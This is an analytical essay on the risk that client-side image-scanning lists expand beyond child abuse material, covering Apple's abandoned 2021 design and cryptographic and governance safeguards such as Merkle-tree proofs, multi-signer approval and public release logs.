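3. The list is secret, so outsiders are unlikely to notice the change.
4. The company that runs the engine cannot refuse a lawful order to make the change.
5. Therefore, people cannot rely on a promise to use the system narrowly.

This conclusion is weaker than a prediction that every list will expand. If a list had a 5% chance of gaining a new category each year, the chance of an expansion within ten years would be about 40%.

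### How well the premises hold up

Adding a hash to a list costs almost nothing, but acting on the matches can be expensive. Abelson and colleagues estimate that if a large messaging system wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, people would have to assess millions of messages. A government that added protest photographs to a list would need staff to review the matches, or would have to accept many mistakes. Scanning would still be much cheaper than older methods of surveillance. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, which discourages police from listening to people without a good reason.

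The effort needed to add a new target also depends on how engineers build the system. Some speed cameras detect only vehicles that break the limit at one location, and software in photocopiers stops people from copying banknotes. Nobody could make either detect protest leaflets just by editing a list.

There is good evidence that powerful people will want new targets. A 2020 resolution on encryption by EU governments covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Europol asked about other areas of crime before the EU's proposed scanning system existed, and film studios went to court to use BT's filter. Some requests may be hard to oppose. Abelson and colleagues note that NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, also looks for missing children, so they would not be surprised by pressure to add face recognition to scanning on phones. But those who want an expansion do not always get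 it, and Europol so far has not.

The claim about secrecy fits the known cases least well. The court order against BT, Russia's new grounds for blocking and the Home Office's wider immigration watchlist were all public. Lists can expand without secrecy, so the argument does not really depend on this premise.

Secrecy matters more for lists of abuse images, which outsiders cannot lawfully check. Even an inspector who saw every picture behind the hashes might miss an added target. Abelson and colleagues describe an attack in which someone alters an abuse image so that its hash also matches another picture, such as a photograph of the Tiananmen protests. The inspector would see only the abuse image, but the engine would flag the protest photograph too.

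Companies can sometimes resist a lawful order. BT fought the film studios in court, and Apple withdrew an encryption feature from Britain in 2025 after the government ordered it to provide access. But a company with many customers or staff in a country will usually obey that country's government in the end. Apple moved its Chinese users' cloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Abelson and colleagues think Australia, Britain and the EU already have laws that would let them order companies to retarget existing scanning systems.

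With these corrections, the premises still support the cautious conclusion that a company's promise gives little protection against a government that can change the law. Abelson and colleagues go further, saying they found no design that would help the police substantially without unduly endangering law-abiding people. That broader conclusion also depends on their claims about hacking and how easily offenders could evade the scanning.

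### Independent curators and narrow designs

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson gave the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Levy was technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but they stressed that the paper was not government policy. They treat mission creep as a legitimate worry but call it "relatively simple to fix".

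Levy and Robinson's main safeguard is to leave the list to child protection charities. The charities would agree on a single list, publish a fingerprint of it so anyone could check that the copies matched, and let outsiders audit the pictures in private. They know of no law that would let an oppressive government force a charity in another country to add a picture.

The companies' moderators would be another check, because they would start to see any unrelated pictures that somebody at the charity had secretly added.

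Levy and Robinson also suggest a design that leaves reporting to the user. A language model on a child's phone could look for signs of grooming, warn the child and encourage them to report the conversation. Someone who repurposed that model could change the warnings, but would not receive any messages unless the user chose to send them.

Apple's 2021 design already relied partly on independent curators. A hash could go on the list only if child safety organisations in two separate jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would learn of matches only after a phone had at least 30. Abelson and colleagues reply that Apple could drop these rules under pressure. They add that two friendly governments could cooperate, and ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes.

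Independent curators also cannot stop a government from ordering the company to load a second list, as the High Court did with BT's filter. Levy and Robinson recognise a similar danger, that a regulator with duties beyond child safety could use the database "legally but covertly" to look for terrorist images. They expect the legal and policy problems to be harder than the technical ones.

These safeguards would probably work well against a dishonest employee or a foreign government pressuring a charity, but they would do much less against a legislature that can change the rules for the charity, the company and the police at once.

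### Software that already has more access

Levy and Robinson point out that a phone's operating system and antivirus programs already have more powerful access to the device than a scanner in a messaging app would. An antivirus company can often run any code it chooses on a particular customer's device. If people already live with that risk, a target list may seem to add little to it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a phone without a scanner is safe from its manufacturer. It is even more convincing for services that keep unencrypted messages on their servers, because their operators could already search those messages for anything.

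Abelson and colleagues answer that antivirus software works for the user, while a scanner works against them. The distinction is not quite so clear, because some antivirus and fraud-detection tools also produce evidence against the device's owner, as Levy and Robinson note.

A better answer is that a list makes repurposing easier. To turn an operating system into a search tool, a government would have to make the manufacturer write new software. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone, and Apple fought the demand in court. If a scanner were already installed, the government could instead ask for a few new entries in a file that changes all the time. The manufacturer would gain little new power, but governments could use its existing power more easily, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

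### Expansion that voters want

Adding a new category to a list may be a good idea. Abelson and colleagues predict that courts may order phone scanners to block intimate images shared without consent, and they acknowledge in the 2024 version of their paper that this could reduce the harm to victims. If a parliament approved the change after debate, many people would see it as an improvement. If you would welcome an expansion, the risk of it is no reason to reject the system.

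The critics reply that democracies do not always control surveillance well. In 2006 the EU required phone and internet companies to keep records of everybody's communications, and its highest court did not strike the law down until 2014. In 2013 the public learned from a leak that American officials had interpreted the Patriot Act as allowing them to collect domestic phone records in bulk. The European law was at least public from the start, so people could challenge it.

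National votes are also a poor way to approve changes to a worldwide list. Apple planned to use one list for all its users, and voters in one country cannot consent for people in another.

### The cost of not scanning

Rejecting scanning also causes harm, some of it to abused children. Levy and Robinson explain that a victim is harmed again every time somebody shares a picture of the abuse. In 2021, Britain's National Crime Agency passed on 20,038 industry reports to local police forces and its own teams. The agency credits such reports with more than 6,500 arrests or voluntary interviews that year, and with the protection of more than 8,700 children. End-to-end encryption could prevent some of these reports from being made in future.

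Levy and Robinson doubt that companies could make up the loss by analysing who contacts whom. They examined a Facebook system that finds spammers and fake accounts from their connections and behaviour. When 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, it found only half of all abusive accounts. They expect worse results for child abuse, because a spammer contacts thousands of people while an offender may befriend only a few children and otherwise behave normally. Police would also struggle to persuade a judge to grant a warrant based on a score nobody could explain.

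The British figures cover every kind of industry report, so they do not show how many children a list of known images protected. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that they cannot link individual reports to convictions. Scanning on phones might also catch fewer offenders than scanning on servers. Abelson and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could stop the software from recognising 99.9% of their test images by making nearly invisible changes to them. Offenders could also switch to another app.

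Abelson and colleagues also draw on a report by Laura Draper, which divides online child sexual exploitation into four problems: abuse images, pictures children take of themselves, trafficking and live-streamed abuse. A list of known images cannot detect a live stream, and it can detect a child's own picture only after somebody has added it to the list. Levy and Robinson agree that image sharing is only part of the problem. They concede that an offender could modify an app to disable its scanner, but note that a child being groomed is very unlikely to do so.

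Neither side can say how many children would be protected by scanning on phones, or how likely a harmful expansion would be, but some designs clearly balance the two better than others. A warning that stays on a child's phone could help a potential victim and would be of little use for surveillance, while a system that reports everybody's matches carries much more of the risk that Abelson and colleagues describe.

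### When a slippery slope argument is sound

Abelson and colleagues are making a slippery slope argument, which many people regard as a fallacy. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh disagrees. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), he uses the term for any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will make a decision you oppose.

A common reply is that a society able to stop now will also be able to stop later. Volokh answers that different people may be deciding later. You may see a clear line between abuse images and protest photographs, but that doesn't help if most voters or legislators would draw the line elsewhere.

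A first step can lead to a second by making the second cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on police cameras in the street, where 20% of voters oppose cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. However, 30% of the people who like cameras in principle think they cost too much.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Buy cameras with face recognition | 42% |
| Buy cameras without face recognition | 56% |
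| Add face recognition, at no extra cost, to cameras already in place | 60% |

Voters would reject cameras with face recognition if somebody proposed them at the start. But they would approve simple cameras, and then approve face recognition once they had paid for the cameras. The people who wanted only simple cameras would cast the deciding votes and end up with the result they opposed, even though nobody had changed their mind about surveillance.

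To show that this has happened with a target list, researchers would need to know what the new use would have cost without the existing engine, and have evidence that somebody had wanted it earlier but found it too expensive. British website blocking is partial evidence, because internet providers already needed most of the equipment to block abuse images. But Sky paid for a separate system to block pirate sites, so cheap reuse cannot be the whole explanation.

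A first step can also change attitudes, because people often assume a practice is acceptable if the law allows it. Volokh gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph lawbreakers, but others will conclude that it may record anything that happens in public, and they may then accept cameras on every street.

Volokh expects attitudes to change most when people have no strong views, trust the legal system and find the subject complicated. Hash matching probably meets at least the last condition. The best evidence of such a change would be surveys of the same people before and after a system began, compared with surveys in a place without one. A politician citing abuse-image scanning as a precedent for terrorism scanning is weaker evidence, because the politician may have wanted both from the start.

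Finally, a series of small steps may meet less resistance than one large step. People have limited time for politics and may ignore a minor change, and Volokh observes that journalists tend to lose interest by the sixth or seventh step. Showing this effect would require evidence that people would have opposed the whole change if it had been proposed all at once. The Home Office's three immigration policies within a year fit the pattern only partly, since the third attracted national criticism within a month.

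Volokh also discusses ways to make a slope less slippery. A constitutional right that rules out the later step can make the first step safer to accept, and a government could deliberately buy cameras that do not work with face recognition. He warns that blocking a modest proposal can backfire if it leads an angry public to demand something more drastic. For example, a company that refused to look for abuse images might provoke a law against end-to-end encryption.

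### Why the known cases do not give a rate

The documented cases show that lists can expand and how it happens, but not how often. Most became known through a leak, a court case or a news report, and lists still used only for their original purpose rarely make the news.

Expansion can look more common than it is if lists that expand get more coverage than lists that do not. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 lists expand, and that journalists and researchers write about 30% of those and 2% of the rest. The public would then know of 30 lists that expanded and 18 that did not, which would suggest that more than 60% of lists expand, when the true figure is 10%.

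Outsiders can also undercount expansion. If a curator expands a secret list and nobody finds out, outsiders will count it as a list that kept its purpose.

Volokh suggests studying cases in which a slippery slope seemed plausible but did not occur. The abuse-image databases that have not expanded to other kinds of material are useful examples, though they are not a random sample either.

A fair sample would include every list-based monitoring system launched in certain countries during a fixed period, such as 2005 to 2015, even obscure and abandoned ones. Researchers could look for them in procurement records, legislation and company announcements. They would record each system's purpose from documents published at its launch, before looking at what happened next, and then follow the system for ten years. They would count new categories, second lists and changes of use separately, and note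 whether anyone had debated each change beforehand.

A system that closed after three years should count as three years of evidence, because nobody knows what would have happened in the remaining seven years. If the researchers could not inspect a secret list, they should record the result as unknown.

Even an accurate rate would not show that the first list caused the later expansion. Researchers would need to compare places that built a system with places that did not. Germany dropped its plan for a child abuse filter, but its internet providers still began to block piracy sites in 2021, ten years after the British ruling against BT. A comparison of two countries proves very little, but a comparison of many could show whether having a system makes expansion more likely or only makes it happen sooner.

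### Why Apple dropped its plan

Apple eventually accepted much of the critics' argument. When it announced its scanning plan in August 2021, it promised to refuse any government's demand to add other kinds of image. It paused the plan the following month and abandoned it in December 2022. Apple kept a separate feature that warns children about nude pictures on their devices and does not report the pictures to the company.

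In August 2023, Heat Initiative, a child safety group, pressed Apple to reconsider. Erik Neuenschwander, the company's director of user privacy and child safety, replied in a letter that scanning for one type of content could open the way to bulk surveillance and create a desire to search other encrypted services. He warned of a "slippery slope of unintended consequences" and wrote that scanning everybody's stored data would also give thieves new weaknesses to exploit.

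The letter is good evidence that Apple, which knew the design best, was worried about the risk of expansion. It is weaker evidence of how large that risk was, because Apple also had commercial reasons to change course. Its plan had attracted heavy criticism, and on the day it confirmed the withdrawal it also announced end-to-end encryption for photographs stored in iCloud, which it could advertise as a privacy feature. Apple never put the scanning system into service, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its promise.

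## Proving what is on a secret list

Apple promised in 2021 to refuse any request to add other kinds of image to its list, but nobody can rely on such a promise without a way to check it. Publishing the list would help offenders, and hardly anyone can legally possess the pictures it is based on. Cryptographers have therefore looked for ways to prove facts about a list without revealing it. For example, a company might prove that every phone has the same list, or that a certain newspaper photograph is not on it.

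### Apple's safeguards

Apple withdrew its design in 2022 without ever putting it into service, but the company left detailed documents. In a security review, Apple (2021) set out the properties that the system needed and how it would achieve each one. These matter most for mission creep:

| Requirement | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| Only abuse images lie behind the hashes | Child safety organisations under at least two governments must supply each hash |
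| Nobody can secretly change the list | The list arrives only with the signed operating system, and Apple publishes a fingerprint of each version |
| Nobody can give one user a different list | Apple sends the same operating system to every user in the world |
| The software checks photographs against this list alone | Security researchers can inspect the code |
| The system does not report innocent people | An account needs about 30 matches, and then a person reviews them |

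Apple would first have "blinded" the list by combining each hash with a secret number, so that a phone could use the entries but not read them. When the phone uploaded a photograph to iCloud, it would have attached an encrypted voucher recording the comparison's result. The phone could not have determined whether the photograph matched. Apple's servers could have opened the vouchers for matching photographs only after the account passed the threshold, which would have given Apple a low-resolution copy of each one.

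*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol in which a phone could learn only how many entries the list had. A very large expansion might therefore have attracted attention, but a few hundred protest photographs would have gone unnoticed among the routine additions. Matches from before and after an update would have counted together towards the threshold.

Apple acknowledged that it could not inspect the pictures, and assumed that harmless ones might get onto a curator's list by mistake or under pressure. Requiring two curators to list an image is a good protection against one curator's mistake, as long as they work independently. If one routinely copied the other's hashes, an error could spread to both lists and pass Apple's test. The rule would also make the system miss a newly discovered abuse image until a second organisation had listed it.

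An outside auditor could have checked that Apple had used only the entries the curators' lists had in common. Each curator would have given the auditor a statement identifying the full list it had sent, and Apple would have proved its compliance in a secure room on its campus. The auditor would not have needed to see any pictures or readable hashes. But Apple would have passed this audit even if two curators had supplied the hash of the same protest leaflet.

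Human reviewers were meant to catch that by deciding whether the low-resolution copy showed child sexual abuse, whatever the list contained. A reviewer who saw a leaflet would have rejected it and alerted Apple's engineers. As Apple pointed out, anyone who secretly altered the list would also have had to coerce the reviewers, though a government might be able to do that.

### What the threshold protects against

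Apple tested its hash function, NeuralHash, on 100 million harmless photographs and found three false matches. In a separate test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, it found none. To be cautious, the company assumed a much higher rate of one false match per million photographs. It then set a match threshold that any account would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of exceeding by mistake.

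If the errors are independent, the number of false matches in a library of N photographs roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = N/1,000,000, so the chance of exactly k false matches is about e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. Someone with a million photographs would expect one false match and have about a 10⁻³³ chance of 30 or more. That chance would reach one in a trillion only in a library of more than five million photographs.

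Real errors may be less independent than this. People often take a burst of nearly identical photographs, and if one matched by mistake, the others probably would too. A reviewer would then have to catch the error.

The threshold would not stop the system from flagging accounts for a new category of image. Suppose two curators add 500 photographs that circulated during a protest, and one of the organisers has saved 40 of them. If the engine recognises each copy 95% of the time, it will find about 38, and the account is almost certain to pass the threshold. These matches are correct, so a more accurate hash function would only make them more reliable. Someone who had saved just five would stay below the threshold, so the system would mainly expose the people most involved in the protest.

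### How a fingerprint can cover a whole list

Apple planned to publish a "root hash" for every version of its list. The usual way to compute one is with a Merkle tree, which combines the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains.

In a toy example with eight two-digit entries, combining two numbers x and y means computing 3x + 7y and keeping the last two digits. The first pair, 12 and 47, gives 36 + 329 = 365, which becomes 65.

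| Level | Original list | After changing the sixth entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 12, 47, 33, 80, 25, 61, 94, 08 | 12, 47, 33, 80, 25, **62**, 94, 08 |
| Pairs | 65, 59, 02, 38 | 65, 59, **09**, 38 |
| Halves | 08, 72 | 08, **93** |
| Root | 28 | **75** |

Changing 61 to 62 alters one value at each level, including the root. Anyone who wrote down the original root would know that the list had changed, even if they had never seen any of its entries.

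The tree also allows an inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is on the list without revealing the rest of it. To prove that 33 is the third entry, the curator supplies 80, 65 and 72, the values that somebody needs in order to work up from 33 to the root:

1. 33 and 80 combine to give 59.
2. 65 and 59 combine to give 08.
3. 08 and 72 combine to give 28, which is the published root.

With two-digit numbers, a cheat could easily find another list with the same root. A real system uses a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which makes this practically impossible. Its values are 32 bytes long, so a proof for a list of eight entries takes 96 bytes. Proofs grow slowly as the list gets longer. A list of 2.4 million entries, about the size of GIFCT's database for terrorist material, needs 22 levels, so a proof takes 704 bytes.

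The curator has to blind the entries first. Otherwise, anyone with a particular picture could compute its hash and look for it among the values in a proof.

A published root works only if everyone sees the same one. Apple intended to put its roots on a support page and let users compare them with the value in their phone's settings. A company that wanted to deceive one user could, in theory, show that user a different page. Thomas and colleagues suggest putting each new root in a public log that can only be added to, and asking outside witnesses to sign it. Anyone could then check that the company had not rewritten the log or briefly swapped one list for another.

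### Checking a sample of the pictures

An inspector can use a published root to check a list without looking at every picture. After the curator publishes the root, the inspector chooses entries at random, and the curator has to produce the picture and an inclusion proof for each one. Because the root is already public, the curator cannot remove suspicious entries after learning which ones the inspector wants.

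Checking a random sample of entries would probably reveal a large expansion but miss a small one. If a list of 2.4 million entries included 1,000 protest photographs, a random sample of 10,000 entries would have a 98% chance of containing at least one. If the list included only ten, the chance would be 4%.

Inspectors could do better by concentrating on new entries. The Internet Watch Foundation identified about 6,100 new images and videos a week in 2025. If somebody added ten protest photographs to one week's entries, a random sample of 1,000 would have an 83% chance of including at least one. The inspectors would have to look at hundreds of abuse images every week, and the law would have to allow it. The curator would also have to keep the pictures, which GIFCT does not do.

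The same method could help with police watchlists. London's police could publish a root before each deployment, and a proof that a face was on a list of 15,000 would need only 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A court could later check an entry against the root to decide whether officers had listed somebody before or after stopping them. But the police would have to keep at least part of a list that they now delete, and deleting it protects the people on it.

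### Public verification of Apple's system

Two Princeton researchers, Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, began building a system for finding abuse images in encrypted services two years before Apple announced its plan. They then warned Apple against using this kind of technology, according to MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System* (2021). With Sarah Scheffler, they later designed three ways for the public to check such a system. They present these as partial remedies in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), writing that the underlying problems of trust "cannot be fully resolved by technology alone".

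**Certification by outside groups.** Several organisations approve the list, and anyone can verify their approval. Apple's design allowed for this, because a third party who knew both the original hashes and the blinded list could certify that Apple had converted one into the other correctly. The public code for the paper uses BLS signatures, which many signers can combine into one short signature, so adding certifiers need not make the certificate much longer.

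The value of a certificate depends on what the certifier has examined. A child protection charity could look at the pictures behind the hashes, but a civil liberties group generally could not do so lawfully. It might be able to confirm only that every hash came from an approved curator. Users might still trust the civil liberties group more, even though it had checked less.

**Proof that a lawful picture is not on the list.** A newspaper might ask Apple to prove that the list does not include a photograph from its front page. Apple's list format makes a simple version of this possible. The format is a table in which any given hash can go in only two places, and Apple blinds every entry by multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by the same secret number, α. Apple also publishes L = αG, where G is a standard point on the curve. A proof could then work as follows:

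1. Anyone can take the photograph's hash, y, convert it into a point H(y), and work out the two places in the table where y could be.
2. Apple computes αH(y), the value that would be in one of those places if y were on the list.
3. Apple proves that it used the same α as in L, without revealing α.
4. Anyone can look at the two places. If neither contains αH(y), the photograph's hash is not on the list.

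Such a proof would take about 100 bytes, so a newspaper could get proofs for 10,000 photographs in about a megabyte. It would need new proofs each time the list is updated.

Apple would have to restrict who could request proof that a picture is not on the list. Otherwise an offender could request proof for an abuse image, and a refusal would reveal that the image was on the list. Somebody would therefore have to decide that a picture is lawful before Apple answers. The method also helps only with pictures people think to ask about.

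Proving that a picture is not on the list is harder when the system accepts approximate matches. NeuralHash tolerates some changes to a picture, but Apple's protocol then looks for an identical hash, so only one value has to be ruled out. Facebook's PDQ usually counts two hashes as a match if they differ in up to 30 of their 256 bits. More than 10³⁹ possible hashes are that close to any given picture's hash, too many to rule out one at a time.

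A curator can prove that an exact value is missing from a sorted list by revealing the entries on either side of where it would be. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) applies this idea to the public logs of website security certificates, and proves that a log has left out a certificate by showing that the certificate's time stamp falls between those of two adjacent entries. Sorting does not solve the problem for near matches, because two PDQ hashes that differ only in their first bit would be far apart in the list, and the neighbouring entries would reveal little about whether a near match is present.

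*Zero Knowledge Sets* describes a more private method for exact entries, in which the owner of a secret set can prove that an item is in the set or missing from it without revealing anything else. Committing to the set takes at most 2k modular exponentiations per entry, where k is the security level. These calculations are fairly slow, and with k = 128, a list of 2.4 million entries would need up to about 600 million of them. A large company could manage that for an occasional update, but it would burden a charity that changes its list twice a day.

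**Later notice of false matches.** Users would eventually receive a notice if the system had wrongly matched their pictures. Under Apple's plan, a reviewer who saw 30 harmless photographs would have rejected the matches, but the company did not promise to tell the person who had taken the photographs. If many users received notices about pictures from the same protest, they could compare the notices and work out what had happened.

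Whether a notice is sent depends on who decides if a match was false. If a government had ordered Apple to look for protest photographs, Apple might treat a match as correct and send no notice. This protocol is therefore better at exposing errors and secret additions than at exposing an expansion that the operator has accepted.

The code seems to have remained a research project. Its developers last changed it in December 2022, a month before they released the paper, according to the software's Ecosyste.ms index page, *citp/public-verification*.

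### Google's blocklisting protocols

Google's engineers designed a system that warns users or blocks harmful content but does not report anyone. They intended it for known items such as phishing pages, malware and abuse images, and took no position on whether anyone should deploy it. It works like this:

1. Each curator computes a SHA-256 hash of every item on its list and signs the hash.
2. The operator decides which entries to use, and might accept only those that two or more curators have signed. It blinds each hash h by raising it to a secret power, B, and locks the signatures with a key that only somebody who has the item can obtain.
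3. The phone downloads this list and checks its root against the public log.
4. To check a picture, the phone raises the picture's hash to its own secret power, A, and sends the result, h^A, to the operator. The operator raises that to the power B and returns it. The phone then removes A, which leaves h^B.
5. If h^B corresponds to an entry on the phone's list, the phone unlocks the signatures. It blocks the picture or warns the user only if the signatures are valid.

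The operator does not learn what the picture was or whether it matched. If somebody repurposed the system, it could stop people from sharing a leaflet, but it could not identify them unless the operator also changed the software.

If the phone blocked a user's leaflet, the user would also have evidence. They could show a journalist the leaflet and the curator's signature, and the curator could not plausibly deny having listed it. Apple's design offered no such evidence, because it kept the result of each match hidden from the phone.

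Thomas and colleagues also propose time limits on signatures. Without them, an operator could keep blocking an item after the curator had withdrawn it and still show the old signature as justification.

Storing the whole list on the phone makes checking fast but takes up space, so the paper also describes a version that keeps the list on a server. The phone sends an encrypted request, and the server finds the relevant section of the list without being able to tell which section it has sent. The researchers' measurements imply roughly the following costs for a list of 2.4 million entries with one curator:

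| | List on the phone | List on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent storage on the phone | 235 MB | None |
| Phone's computing time per check | 0.17 milliseconds | About 6 milliseconds |
| Data sent and received per check | 64 bytes | About 103 kilobytes |
| Server's computing time per check | 0.08 milliseconds | About 4.6 seconds |

A modern phone could easily run the first version. The second would probably be too expensive for a large messaging service.

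Both use exact hashes, so an attacker cannot craft a harmless picture that matches a listed one, but offenders can easily evade detection. Apple's system would have recognised more altered copies than Google's, but its matches would have been much harder to verify.

Google's researchers judged that no earlier proposal, including Apple's, let a phone prove where a list entry came from, that everyone had the same list, or that an auditor could reconstruct it. This seems a little harsh on Apple, which had promised in its security review to publish root hashes and allow outside audits. The comparison cites Apple's technical summary of the matching system instead of that review. Still, the audits would have depended on Apple's cooperation, and a user could not have started one.

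The researchers assume that people will report harmless entries through Google's appeal process and that their complaints will lead to corrections. But reporting an entry reveals that the user had the item, and somebody in an authoritarian country might be afraid to admit having a banned leaflet. The researchers suggest complaining anonymously or through a journalist.

### Limiting what an operator can claim or see

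In some systems, a dishonest operator could claim that everything matches. *Credibility in Private Set Membership* (Garg and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for services that tell people whether their password has leaked. A dishonest service could tell all its users that their passwords were on a list of stolen passwords, and frighten them into choosing new ones. The paper's protocols prevent a service from faking a match with a password it does not know.

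For a picture blocklist, a similar guarantee would stop an operator from blocking everything a certain person sent and claiming it was on the list. The operator would need to have each picture, or at least its hash, beforehand. A curator could still list a leaflet, because the curator already has a copy.

In *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content* (2023), James Bartusek and colleagues tried to limit what an operator can see. They modified Apple's protocol so that a messaging company could trace who first sent an item from a fixed set. The set is built into the system's keys, and the company cannot trace messages outside the set, even if it cheated when creating the keys.

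This is a stronger protection than a promise to open only certain messages. A company that wanted to trace protest leaflets would have to issue new keys, and could not use them to trace messages that people had already sent. But abuse-image lists change constantly, so new keys would be routine. Users would still need a way to tell an update that added new abuse images from one that added leaflets.

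### Where the proofs stop

All these methods rely on people to decide what belongs on the list. Two allied governments could agree to add the same picture, so a system could require five certifiers, in countries that distrust one another, to approve each image. The system would be much harder to misuse, but it would also miss every abuse image that any of the five had not yet approved.

An inspector also cannot tell from a hash which picture produced it. The inspector can ask for the picture and recompute the hash, but unless the system uses exact hashes, this check would not expose an abuse image that somebody had altered to have the same hash as a protest photograph.

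A public log has a different weakness, because legitimate updates also change the root. A curator that updated its list twice a day would publish about 730 roots a year, and the root of the first list to include a protest photograph would look like all the others. The curator could make changes easier to interpret by keeping a separate tree for each legal category and publishing the criteria and number of entries for each. A new category would then need a new tree, which everyone could see. A dishonest curator could still hide leaflets in the tree for abuse images, although random inspections might find them.

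If the curator created a tree for protest photographs, all the proofs would still work. They could establish that every phone had the same list, that the approved organisations had signed it, and that nobody had altered it afterwards. Whether anyone should search for protest photographs is a political question, and a legislature that wanted them on the list could change the criteria.

Even experts can overlook risks outside the part of a system that they have proved secure. *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, 2026) points out that hardly anyone questioned the mathematical proofs for Apple's plan. Critics objected instead that the plan placed too much trust in the company's staff and gave users no way to detect abuse. The paper proposes that designers describe three layers of a system: the cryptography, the ordinary software around it, and the human decisions that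 no software can verify. Choosing pictures for a list would belong mainly to the last layer.

When Canetti and colleagues applied this method to Apple's design, they found a risk that they believe nobody had publicly discussed since 2021. The risk arises if the company stores photographs using convergent encryption, which derives each file's key from the file itself. Identical files then remain identical when encrypted, so the company can save space by storing only one copy. But somebody who had an abuse image could encrypt it and search for the result among users' files, identifying people who had far fewer than 30 listed pictures. The same search would find exact copies of a protest leaflet, even if nobody had added it to the list.

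## Limiting who can change a list and what it can be used for

A company can prove that every phone has the same target list and still add protest photographs to it in the next update. Designers can make that harder by requiring several bodies to approve each change, giving outsiders time to object, or building a detector that is of little use for other purposes. These controls face their hardest test when a government secretly orders the company to cooperate, as Britain did with Apple in 2025.

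### Approval by three signers out of five

Suppose five organisations each hold a private key for signing lists, and every phone stores the five matching public keys. When a new list arrives, the phone computes its hash and checks which signatures are valid. It ignores signatures from anyone else and counts each organisation only once. If at least three have signed, the phone installs the list; otherwise it keeps the old one.

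If changing the list requires signatures from three of the five organisations, a government that coerces two cannot change it alone. When two organisations are coerced or absent, the other three can approve routine updates only if they all agree. If two are absent and the government controls a third, it can block every update until the remaining two accept the entry it wants. A government that controls three can install any list it likes.

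When a change needs k of n signatures, k dishonest signers can force one through and n − k + 1 can block one. A higher k gives more protection against bad updates but makes good ones less likely to go through. The table below assumes that a government has a 10% chance of being able to coerce each of the five organisations, that each is unavailable 5% of the time, and that all these events are independent.

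| Signatures needed | Government can install its own list | Absences block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

The assumption that the five signers are independent is doubtful. If all five were charities in one country, a single law might compel them all, and the chance of a bad list would be 10% no matter how many signatures the phone required.

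Signers also have to know what they are signing, because an organisation that automatically approves two updates a day adds no protection. Even a civil liberties group that cannot lawfully view the pictures could refuse to sign a list with a new category or new criteria.

### Updatable rules for AI chips

The most detailed recent work on approving updates concerns AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what the chip does. This processor could enforce rules, such as a ban on training very large models without safety tests. Governments could update the rules after the chips were in use, much as a curator updates a target list.

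*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the proposal, includes code for k-of-n approval that works like the example above. It suggests requiring more signatures to change the whole system than to adjust a number within an agreed range. A scanning system could do the same. For example, it might require two signatures to add images to an existing category, but four to create a new category or loosen the match threshold.

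An operator might ignore an update it disliked, so the proposal also considers licences that expire. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules the chip could run, and a chip without a current licence would stop working. On a phone, forced updates would quickly take a wrongly listed picture off the list, but would also prevent users from keeping an old list to avoid a new category.

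The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a basic arrangement for governments that do not trust one another. All of them must sign a new set of rules, which lapses after a period such as three months unless a majority extends it. No single government can therefore impose a new rule or shut the system down by refusing to sign.

The original idea also included permanent limits on future rules, such as a guarantee that no update could ever make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concede that this is "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language and enforce the definition with software that nobody could later correct. Even if that worked, the people with power over the rules might not agree to limit that power.

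A list of hashes has the same problem, since nobody can write a formula that accepts abuse images and excludes everything else. Three of the five signers could also approve an update that replaces the other two, unless the design requires more signatures for changes to the approval process.

The proposal recommends enforcement only on specialised AI chips, not on personal communication devices, because of the potential for abuse. Client-side scanning would put the control on those personal devices.

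### Waiting periods and expiry dates

A waiting period gives outsiders time to object before a change takes effect. It would leave a fast-changing list of phishing sites out of date and delay the blocking of new abuse images. It works better for rare changes, such as a new category, a new recipient for matches or a new clause in a policy prompt. If a prompt is changing, outsiders could run the old and new versions on the same messages and compare the verdicts.

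The wait has to be long enough for people to notice the change. The Home Office published its wider immigration watchlist policy on 8 October 2026, and the Guardian did not report on it until 4 November. A two-week wait would have ended well before the report, and a 30-day wait three days after it. Somebody must also have the power to stop the change. Most systems would need an exception for emergencies, which would be the obvious way around the rule. An emergency change should therefore lapse within days unless the signers approve it in the normal way.

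If a category has an expiry date, its supporters have to get it renewed, rather than its critics having to get it removed. This can make a difference, as it did when the EU's permission to scan messages lapsed and was reinstated without covering end-to-end encrypted apps.

Renewal can also become a formality. Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets ministers order communications companies to keep the ability to help investigators. Such an order lapses after two years unless the minister renews it, but adding requirements to the order also keeps it in force.

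### Public logs of software releases

A company that controls the phone's operating system could get around all these rules by releasing a version that accepts lists with only one signature. It might send that version only to one suspect. A release log makes this harder to hide. The company records the hash of every version in a public log that nobody can alter afterwards, using the same kind of hash tree that can commit a curator to a list. Phones install only versions that are in the log.

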